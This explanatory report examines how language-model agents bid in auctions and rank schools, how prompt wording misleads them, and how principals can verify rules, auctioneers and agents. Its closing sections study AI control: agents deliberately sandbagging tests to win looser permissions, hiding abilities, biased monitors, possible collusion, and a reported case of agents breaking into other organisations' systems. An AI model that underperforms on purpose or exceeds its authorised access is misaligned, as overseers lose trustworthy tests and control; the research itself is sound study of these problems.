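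Some added explanations worked better. The prompt that Zhu and colleagues call a payoff tree set out two paths. If your bid is the highest, you pay the second-highest bid, and otherwise you pay nothing. It added that your bid determines which path you are on but not the payment. A shorter version, the safety statement, contained the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." Other prompts instructed the models to consider the worst case for each bid or to think about their rivals.

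The next table shows the average distance between bid and value, with and without each addition. The last column shows how often the plans used the kind of language the addition was meant to encourage.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error | Plans with the relevant language |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | $3.20 → $1.29 | 33% → 33% |
| Safety statement | $3.20 → $1.95 | 0% → 0% |
| Consider the worst case | $3.24 → $3.07 | 2% → 43% |
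| What will the others do? | $3.16 → $3.93 | 28% → 43% |
| What do the others expect you to do? | $3.16 → $3.87 | 28% → 51% |
| Everyone is rational and knows that everyone is | $3.16 → $2.13 | 28% → 12% |

The payoff tree and the safety statement improved the bids of all four models. Each effect is statistically significant when considered alone, but falls just short of significance after correcting for the twenty prompts tried. A stricter test that treats each model as a single observation does not confirm either effect, though it has little power with only four observations.

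When Zhu and colleagues asked the models what they expected the other bidders to do, the models wrote more about their opponents and bid further from their values. This fits the first-price explanation, because bidders need to forecast their rivals' bids in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. The last prompt in the table also concerned rivals, but it suggested that all rational bidders might settle on one strategy. The models then wrote less about their opponents and bid better, though this effect is also uncertain with only four models.

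### Better bids without better reasons

The agents' plans predict their bids. When a plan included a specific amount, the bid was almost always very close to it, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 for the four older models. When the plan was to bid below value, the agent did so 97% of the time. These models' mistakes were already in their plans and seldom arose between deciding on a bid and submitting it.

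But a prompt that improved the bids did not necessarily improve the reasons the models gave. After reading the safety statement, the models bid closer to their values, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the statement's central point that the bid does not set the price. The models also stated the payment rule correctly no more often than before. The worst-case prompt filled the plans with relevant vocabulary but barely changed the bids overall, because Claude and Gemma improved while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. Under that prompt, plans that discussed the worst case led to bids no more accurate than those that did not.

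The clock auction gave a similar result. Claude 3.5 Haiku left within 27 cents of its value on average when it stated the rule of staying in until the price reached its value, and within 43 cents when it did not. Both errors are much smaller than its average error of about $2 in sealed auctions.

The experiment does not show that the models' understanding stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues asked for plans of no more than 50 words, which left little room for an argument about incentives. They also scored the plans mainly by searching for key phrases, and a language model that independently classified a sample of the plans agreed only moderately with that scoring. A model may also use a fact from its prompt without repeating it. The experiment does establish that a principal cannot tell from the explanations alone whether a prompt helped. The principal also has to compare the bids with the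 values, which is possible only when somebody knows the values.

### Rankings

In Zhu and colleagues' matching experiment, four copies of a model played students applying to four schools under deferred acceptance. Each prompt listed the student's true order of preference, so the model could rank truthfully by copying it. The prompt also listed the student's priority at each school and the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. The older models still sometimes changed the order. On average, Gemini 2.0 Flash put 7.6% of the six possible pairs of schools in the wrong order, compared with 5.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2.6% for Gemma and 1.0% for GPT-4o.

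The prompt told the models their preferences, so something else must have led them to depart from those preferences. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models were trying to be strategic. Asking the models to consider where they would apply after a rejection raised the average error from 4.2% to 7.8%, and Gemma's from 2.6% to 12.7%. Asking what other students expected them to do raised the average to 9.1%. A short statement that rejections only redirect an applicant to her next choice cut the average to 0.2%.

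The models also played the obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance, in which a student says whether a particular school is her favourite of those left. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors in 179 and 188 decisions respectively, and Gemma made 3 in 210. Claude made 16 in 194, mostly by answering "no" when the school was its favourite. These rates are not comparable with those for complete rankings, which count errors per pair of schools rather than per yes-or-no answer. An earlier measure, which reconstructed a partial ranking from the answers, had shown no errors for any model, so relying on it would have concealed Claude's 16 errors.

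Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, used two later models, GPT-5.2 with its extra reasoning switched off and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants competed for five places in a job, high-school or nursery-school market. Hoshino and colleagues ran each market 100 times with each of five sets of preferences. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easiest for an applicant to see whether lying would help.

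The study compared several procedures in which the agents had to rank places, including deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. The variant reduces a particular kind of waste. Suppose that Ana is on a school's waiting list for a while, and the school rejects Dan because of her. Dan applies elsewhere and sets off a chain of rejections that ends with the school dropping Ana too. Dan has lost a place at the school without any benefit to Ana. The variant finds such cases, removes the school from Ana's ranking and runs the procedure again. Applicants as a group do better, but the procedure is not strategy-proof, because with some sets of preferences an applicant can gain by lying.

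People nevertheless seem to be more truthful under the variant. In a laboratory experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, 65% to 70% of participants ranked truthfully under it, compared with 45% to 55% under ordinary deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues reused the experiment's instructions and three of its sets of preferences with LLM agents, and report that the agents were truthful substantially more often than people under both procedures.

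Strategy-proofness did not reliably predict which procedure drew more honest rankings, however. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but the agents were not always more truthful under it than under the variant, which is not. (In the school version, each place also points to the applicant with the highest priority.)

The outcomes confirm that some agents lied under top trading cycles. When every list is truthful, the procedure always produces an efficient matching, in which no applicant could do better without another doing worse. But in some of the job-market tests, fewer than half of the 100 matchings were efficient, and each inefficient matching must have involved at least one false list. Most agents may still have ranked truthfully. If each of five agents did so 87% of the time, independently of the others, about half of the markets would still contain a false list.

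Some of the false lists may not have worsened the agents' results, since an applicant who knows everybody's preferences can tell when her first choice is out of reach. A high rate of truth-telling is also hard to interpret when the procedure sometimes makes lying advantageous. The agents may have worked out that lying was risky or useless, or they may report the preferences in their prompt without considering the incentives.

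### The same auction in unfamiliar words

Newer models may bid near-perfectly in second-price auctions because they work out from the payment rule that no other bid does better, or because they recognise the auction and recall the answer. A formal argument that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy was the main content of 55% of GPT-5's plans, 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 36% of GPT-5 mini's, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and at most 1.2% of any older model's. These arguments do not show which explanation is correct, because a model can recall a proof as well as an answer.

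How an agent arrives at a truthful bid makes no difference to its principal in an ordinary second-price auction, but it matters once the auction is described in an unfamiliar way. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the paragraph about payment with a menu description like the one Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas designed for people. The new description called the highest rival bid the bidder's "price to win" and left out the phrase "second-highest bid", but it did not change the winner or the payment.

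| Model | Average error, standard wording | Average error, "price to win" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | Almost none | Unaffected |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.12 | $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | $8.70 |
| Four older models | $3.20 | $3.55 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had bid perfectly before, but in this test its errors were larger than the average error of any older model with the standard wording. In 145 plans, most of them from this test, it formally derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. A bidder with an average value of $24.50 would then bid about $8.20 too little, so this mistake alone could account for nearly all of the error.

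The mathematics in those plans was correct for a first-price auction, but the prompt had not described one. This mistake is a more sophisticated and more expensive version of GPT-4o's profit margin. Against two truthful rivals, a bidder who bids two-thirds of her value gives up about a quarter of what she could have earned. If all three do this, the item still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller receives a third less.

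The test suggests that Claude Sonnet 5 relied on recognising the auction, because a model that worked through the stated payment case by case would have found the same answer under either wording. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini passed, which is some evidence that they responded to the rule and not just to a familiar phrase. But the menu description comes from published papers, so they may have recognised that description too. A better test would use a rule that few textbooks cover, such as Li's second-price auction with a random surcharge. It would also vary the wording many times, since one rewording cannot show how often such failures occur.

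Wording also affected Claude Sonnet 5 in clock auctions. On average, it dropped out 49 cents away from its value when the prompt described the bidders' values as independent, but $2.12 away when the prompt described them as related. Each bidder knew its own value exactly in both cases, so its best strategy was the same.

Language models can bid less accurately in harder auctions, even when the auction is described plainly. Shah and colleagues included auctions in which, as with the oil lease, nobody knew the item's exact value and bidders had to allow for the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini came within 1.4% of the theoretical benchmark in all the sealed private-value auctions, but in these harder ones it was 30% away under the first-price rule and 15% away under the second-price rule. These figures rest on only 30 bids each, but they suggest that its accuracy with private values is a poor guide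 to how it would bid for oil leases.

### Longer auctions and other instructions

Most of these experiments consist of a single decision with a single goal. Real principals may use the same agent repeatedly, and may add their own wishes to the instructions.

Shah and colleagues ran repeated sealed-bid auctions in which models saw the results of earlier rounds, and found no meaningful learning. An older model that reasons wrongly in its first auction may therefore repeat the mistake, much as the Houston students kept overbidding. The test does not show how newer models would respond to rivals who change their behaviour, or whether copies of a model would learn to keep prices low together.

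In a longer task, GPT-4o bid in an imitation of eBay, where bidders could raise their maximum bids over several periods. When the auction ended at a fixed time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period. When a late bid extended the auction, only 7% did. People showed the same difference between eBay, where auctions ended at a fixed time, and Amazon's early auction site, where late bids extended them. A last-minute bid leaves rivals no time to respond unless the auction is extended. GPT-4o therefore reacted to the closing rule, although it bid almost identically under three different payment rules.

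Extra instructions can do more harm than repetition. Zhu and colleagues told the older models to be risk-averse, giving the example of a bidder who would pay only $4 for an even chance of $10 or nothing. Truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, so the instruction should have had no effect. Instead, the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and nearly all the plans now mentioned risk. When told to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of $8.40 above its value. In the school-matching task, the risk-averse instruction raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to about 19%.

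A principal could give an instruction of this kind without meaning to change the bid. Someone who tells an agent to be careful with her money probably wants it to avoid paying more than the item is worth. A truthful bid already guarantees that, so bidding less gives her no extra protection. These results come from older models, and a model that has just proved that truthful bidding is dominant may be better at ignoring an irrelevant attitude to risk. Accurate bids under a plain instruction to maximise earnings do not test this, because that instruction contains no attitude to risk for the model to ignore.

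## What a proof lets people trust when agents act for them

A principal who lets an agent bid for her relies on four things:

- the rules of the auction
- the auctioneer, who has to follow them
- her own agent
- the other bidders' agents.

A certificate of strategy-proofness is evidence only about an auction's rules. An auctioneer can publish a valid certificate and then charge the wrong price, and an agent can bid badly even when the auctioneer follows the rules. How much this matters depends on what a person wants from the auction, because other bidders' mistakes undo only some of the benefits of a strategy-proof rule.

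### When another bidder's agent lies

Suppose A values an item at 60 and her agent bids 60 in a second-price auction. B values it at 80, but his agent bids 55, perhaps to keep a profit margin, as older language models planned to do. A wins and pays 55.

| | Both agents truthful | B's agent bids 55 |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 0 | 5 |
| B's gain | 20 | 0 |
| Seller's revenue | 60 | 55 |
| Total | 80 | 60 |

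The lie doesn't harm A. She pays less than the item is worth to her, and no other bid would have earned her more. B loses 20 because of his own agent's bid, and the seller loses 5. But if the designer promised that the item would go to the bidder who values it most, the designer has broken that promise, even though the rules are strategy-proof and everyone followed them.

The theorem compares A's possible bids against whatever B's agent does, so it assumes nothing about B. An efficient result, in which the item goes to the bidder who values it most, depends on both bidders because the auction gives the item to the highest bid. That result is guaranteed only if the bids rank the bidders in the same order as their values.

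Truthful bids always give the item to the bidder who values it most, but some untruthful bids do too. B's agent bid about 69% of his value. If A's agent had used the same fraction, it would have bid 41, and B would have won at that price. The item would have gone to the right bidder, and only the seller would have lost out. An auction among identical agents can therefore be efficient even if every bid is false, while a mixture of truthful and untruthful agents can give the item to the wrong bidder. A designer who tests each model only against copies of itself could miss this problem.

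Other bidders' false bids can still cost a truthful bidder like A money she would otherwise have made. Suppose B values the item at only 50, but his agent bids 70. A loses an item that she would have won for a gain of 10 if both agents had been truthful, and she could have won it only by paying 70. The rules still guarantee that she never pays more than her value, and that no other bid would have done better against the bids she actually faced. A Bayesian incentive compatible rule does not give her the second guarantee.

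### What each party can conclude

| Party | What the certificate supports | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| User | No other bid earns more under the stated rules | The auctioneer follows the rules; her agent bids the value she gave it |
| Designer | No principal gains by having an agent lie | How the agents that take part actually bid, including against each other |
| Regulator | The auctioneer's claim about incentives is correct | Records of bids and payments; for claims about efficiency, the designer's evidence as well |

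The user has the shortest list, since she can choose her bid without evidence about the other bidders' agents.

Designers need that evidence, but good rules can still help when agents are imperfect. In a study by Hoshino and colleagues, agents sometimes submitted false rankings, yet the matching procedures generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation over the same places.

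A regulator who wants to stop auctioneers from overcharging can compare their records of bids with the prices they charged, whether or not the bidders were honest. But to judge whether public licences go to the companies that can make the most of them, she also needs to know whether companies bid what the licences were worth to them. She could see from the records that A bid 60 and B bid 55, but not that B valued the licence at 80.

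### Evidence about the rules and the auctioneer

A bidding program that checks a certificate before joining an auction still cannot verify that the auctioneer's server follows the published rules. Bai and colleagues suggest that auctioneers might also certify that the software matches its specification and that bidders cannot gain by colluding or using false names. They also mention a proposal for a "rationality authority", in which separate verifiers supply the checking procedures so that bidders need not get them from the auctioneer.

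Another approach is to put a trusted intermediary between the bidders and the auctioneer. Kang and Parkes (2006), in *Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments*, describe a program that receives the bids, passes them on, and examines each result before it takes effect. It vetoes any result that, together with earlier ones, proves that the mechanism is not strategy-proof. The program relies on a theorem that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it meets two conditions:

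- The price a participant faces for each outcome does not depend on her own report.
- At those prices, she gets the outcome that is best for her according to her report.

Both conditions concern reports and not true values, so the check works even if every bidder lies, and it never vetoes a strategy-proof mechanism.

Kang and Parkes also show that a bidder may be able to rely on truthful bidding long before the intermediary has seen every possible input. Suppose the intermediary has already seen a bidder win with a bid of 60 against a rival bid of 50, and pay 50. If A, who values the item at 60, bids 60 against 50, the mechanism must again give her the item for 50 or the intermediary will veto the result. If she bids 55 and the mechanism offers her the item for 45, the intermediary vetoes the result because the price of winning against the same rival bid has changed. No other bid can get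 her a better result that passes the check, so bidding 60 is her best choice even if the mechanism later turns out to break the rules for other combinations of bids.

This requires the intermediary to record what happened for each combination of rival bids. With four bidders and ten possible values, it may need 1,000 records. If the auctioneer declares that only the highest rival bid affects the price, ten records are enough.

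The method assumes a fixed mechanism and an honest intermediary, so it moves part of the bidder's trust from the auctioneer to the intermediary. In a second-price auction with published rules, an intermediary that sees every bid can recompute the price. It would notice if the auctioneer charged bidder A 59 based on a bid that nobody had submitted, but not if the auctioneer's accomplice had submitted that bid in the usual way.

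Cryptography can replace some of this trust. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) starts from an auction in which each bidder first sends a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The commitment reveals nothing about the bid, and the bidder cannot change the bid later. Once all the commitments are in, the bidders open them.

The auctioneer can still cheat by submitting sealed bids of its own. Suppose A has bid 60 and her only real rival 50, and the auctioneer has added fake bids of 55, 59 and 65. After A and her rival have opened their bids, the auctioneer opens the 55 and the 59 but leaves the 65 sealed. If the rules count unopened bids as zero, A wins and pays 59 instead of 50. Requiring everybody to open every bid would prevent this, but a real bidder may lose her connection, and if the auction had to wait for her,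 anybody could block a sale by submitting a sealed bid and disappearing. Bidders could instead pay a deposit that they forfeit for any bid they leave sealed. This would make the trick expensive, as long as the auctioneer doesn't get the money.

### Constraining and testing one's own agent

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a principal, such as a user, could not reliably infer an agent's intentions even by observing its internal states. It recommends instead limiting the outcomes the agent can bring about and giving it incentives to act as the principal wishes.

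In a sealed-bid auction, it is easy to limit the agent to a short program that takes the principal's value, checks the auction's certificate, and submits that value as the bid. If the certificate fails the check, the program doesn't bid. A person can read the whole program or prove that it does what it should. No language model chooses the bid, so the principal doesn't have to trust a model's reasoning.

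The constraint has to apply to the bid itself. Albayaydh and Zhao designed agents whose messages must go through a tool that accepts only correctly formatted ones. This prevents malformed bids, but B's bid of 55 is as correctly formatted as a bid of 80.

A program of this kind does only what a proof of strategy-proofness justifies. It does not account for the principal's budget or for a better auction tomorrow, either of which can make a lower bid more profitable. It also needs a value to submit. If the principal doesn't know what a used camera is worth to her, she may ask a language model to estimate it from the listing. If the model overestimates her value by 10, she loses as much as if she had overbid by 10, even though the program worked correctly. The seller, who writes the listing, has a motive to push that estimate up.

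A principal who wants a language model to choose the bids has to test it instead. She can invent values, give them to the agent and compare them with its bids. She should use the same model, instructions and description of the rules as in the real bidding, because changes in wording and irrelevant instructions have both led models to misbid. She also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could upgrade the model behind its agents and alter how they negotiate without the messages revealing the change.

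Results alone can mislead an auditor. One who checked only who won would have rated the two models in the auction experiment as equally good, although only one reliably bid its exact value. Short tests can also mislead. If an agent bids truthfully in all 30 of 30 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

A designer faces a harder task, because she can't see the principals' instructions or values. She could ask them to run trials with values she supplies, but a principal may use different instructions in the real auction. She could also offer everyone a simple program that bids the value they enter, which would remove the agents' mistakes but require the principals to trust her with their values.

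### Checking messages while the auction runs

Agents that belong to different owners need a common way of communicating. One widely adopted standard is Google's Agent2Agent, which specifies how agents find each other, hand over tasks and exchange messages. It does not require a negotiation to be efficient or truthful. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding a checker that examines every message before delivering it. In a sealed-bid auction, the checker enforces three rules:

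- Only the auctioneer may receive a bid before the auction closes.
- Each bid comes with a hash, a short code computed from the bid and a random number. The bidder later reveals both, and they must match the hash, so she cannot change her bid.
- The auctioneer must charge the VCG payment, here the second-highest bid.

The checker sends back any message that breaks a rule. In bargaining, if a message follows the rules but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the checker delivers it and marks it for later inspection.

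If this checker had supervised the auction between A and B, it would have found no errors. B's agent sends a bid of 55 with a valid hash and later reveals the same bid. The auctioneer names A as the winner and charges her 55, which is correct. The checker could detect B's underbid only by comparing it with B's value of 80, which appears in no message. Albayaydh and Zhao had the checker switched on throughout the auctions in which the smaller model almost never bid its exact value.

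A knows what the item is worth to her, so she can add a stricter check to her own agent that blocks any bid that differs from that value. She cannot check B's agent this way unless B tells her, or a checker they both trust, what the item is worth to him.

The hash does not protect A from the auctioneer either. In the commitment auction, nobody can read a bid until the bidder opens it, but in Albayaydh and Zhao's design, the auctioneer receives the bid with its hash and can read it at once. If the auctioneer sees A's bid of 60 before the auction closes, an accomplice can bid 59. The order of the messages, the hashes and the price will all still be correct.

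Message checks helped somewhat in a bargaining task where two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. The table covers 30 negotiations per model and condition in which agents had to use fixed message formats.

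| Model | Average share of the best total, checker off → on | Standard deviation, checker off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% → 78% | 15 → 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% → 83% | 6.6 → 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that checking makes results more predictable but does little to improve their average quality. The evidence comes mainly from the smaller model, because the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. Both sides of every negotiation used the same model, so the experiment does not cover the usual case, where an agent negotiates with a stranger's agent that may run on a different model.

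They acknowledge that their checker can catch only violations that someone has written down as rules. An agent could mislead another in ordinary language while filling in every field correctly. The checker and the proof also cover only moves inside the protocol. This limit matters because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation.

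### Agents with unknown goals and abilities

Testing an agent is useful only if it behaves the same way in the test as it will later. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) do not assume this in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They study a designer who doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can do, and who must decide how far to let it act for her.

In the proof for the second-price auction, the verifier knows the payoff formula, and only the bidder's value is private. In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the agent's entire payoff function is private, and so are the actions available to it and the information it can obtain. The interaction has three steps:

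1. The agent makes a report. This can be a literal statement, but also a test score, an answer in an interview, or its conduct during a trial period.
2. The designer recommends an action and sets rewards or permissions that depend on the report.
3. The agent learns something about the situation and acts.

The agent therefore has to be obedient as well as honest. Bergemann and colleagues require that it cannot gain by misreporting, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both. An agent would do both if, for example, it posed as a weak system to get loose permissions and then misused them. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction have no recommendation to follow, because the auctioneer carries out the result.

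An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake one, because it would have to pass a test that is beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Whether a test is useful despite sandbagging depends on how an agent's goals vary with its abilities. In one of their examples, restated here in terms of shopping, the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The agent learns this amount, but its principal does not. The agent wants to overspend by a certain sum, called its bias, and the principal's loss is the square of the error. The principal can set a spending limit.

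If the bias is 20, her best limit is 80. The agent reaches the limit whenever the right amount is above 60, and in those cases the right amount averages 80. In general, her best limit is 100 minus the bias, if the bias is at most 50.

Now suppose there are two kinds of agent. A basic agent can handle purchases only up to 60, while an advanced one can handle any purchase. The principal does not know which kind she has, so she bases the limit on a test.

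| | Basic agent | Advanced agent | Advanced agent's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rises with ability | Bias 10, limit 60 | Bias 50, limit 50 | Fail the test and get 60 |
| Bias falls with ability | Bias 50, limit 50 | Bias 10, limit 90 | Pass the test and get 90 |

In the second row, the test works perfectly because the basic agent would like the higher limit but cannot pass. In the first row, an advanced agent gets more freedom by pretending to be basic. If both kinds are equally likely, the principal's best policy is a limit of 60 for everybody, and the test does not help her. Bergemann and colleagues prove the same for a continuous range of abilities. A test is as good as knowing the agent's type when bias falls with ability, but no better than a single limit for all when bias rises with ability.

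Goals are harder to test than abilities because an agent may be able to claim any goals. In another example, every agent can handle any purchase and can imitate an agent with any other bias. As long as the possible biases are not too large, a single limit for all agents does at least as well as any set of options the agent could choose from. If the bias is equally likely to be 10 or 50, the best limit is about 64, whatever the agent says about itself.

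A principal might ask a second agent to watch the first. Suppose the monitor can tell how biased the purchasing agent is, but would itself like to overspend by 10. The purchasing agent has a bias of 30 with some probability and otherwise no bias. The formulas in the paper imply that the principal should give the monitor more power as that probability rises:

| Probability that the purchasing agent is biased | Best power for the monitor |
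|---|---|
| Below 9% | Approve the agent, or replace its choice with a fixed amount |
| 9% to 12% | Set spending limits |
| Above 12% | Set the agent's rewards |

A monitor that controls the rewards can fully correct the agent's bias, but it then makes the agent overspend by 10, as the monitor itself would. Bergemann and colleagues show how to avoid this by letting the monitor choose only from a prepared list of reward schemes. If the monitor picks a scheme that doesn't match the agent's true bias, the scheme sometimes leads the agent to make an extreme purchase, and the monitor loses more than it could gain. The principal needs to know only the monitor's maximum possible bias.

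Most of these results, like the revelation principle in general, allow other equilibria. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to design mechanisms that rule out bad ones, such as those in which agents collude. They kept their examples deliberately simple and describe the paper as preliminary.

For auctions, the framework separates A's payoff, which the certificate covers, from the aims of her agent, who chooses the bid and may be pursuing something else. If so, the theorem gives the agent no reason to bid 60. A must either supply a reason through rewards or use a program that can only submit her value.

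The framework also implies limits on what a principal can learn from testing a language model. A model that finds the truthful bid under unfamiliar rules has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may be hiding it. Under the framework, a model would hide its ability only if a lower score led to treatment it preferred, so the principal can make tests more reliable by not rewarding failure. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model will use its ability for her when real money is at stake.

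It is debatable whether language models have goals, but Bergemann and colleagues say their theory applies to any system whose choices are consistent enough, since "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent choices. They add that a model's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, so their results hold for a given prompt. A bidder who tests her agent with one set of instructions and sends it to the auction with another has in effect tested a different agent.
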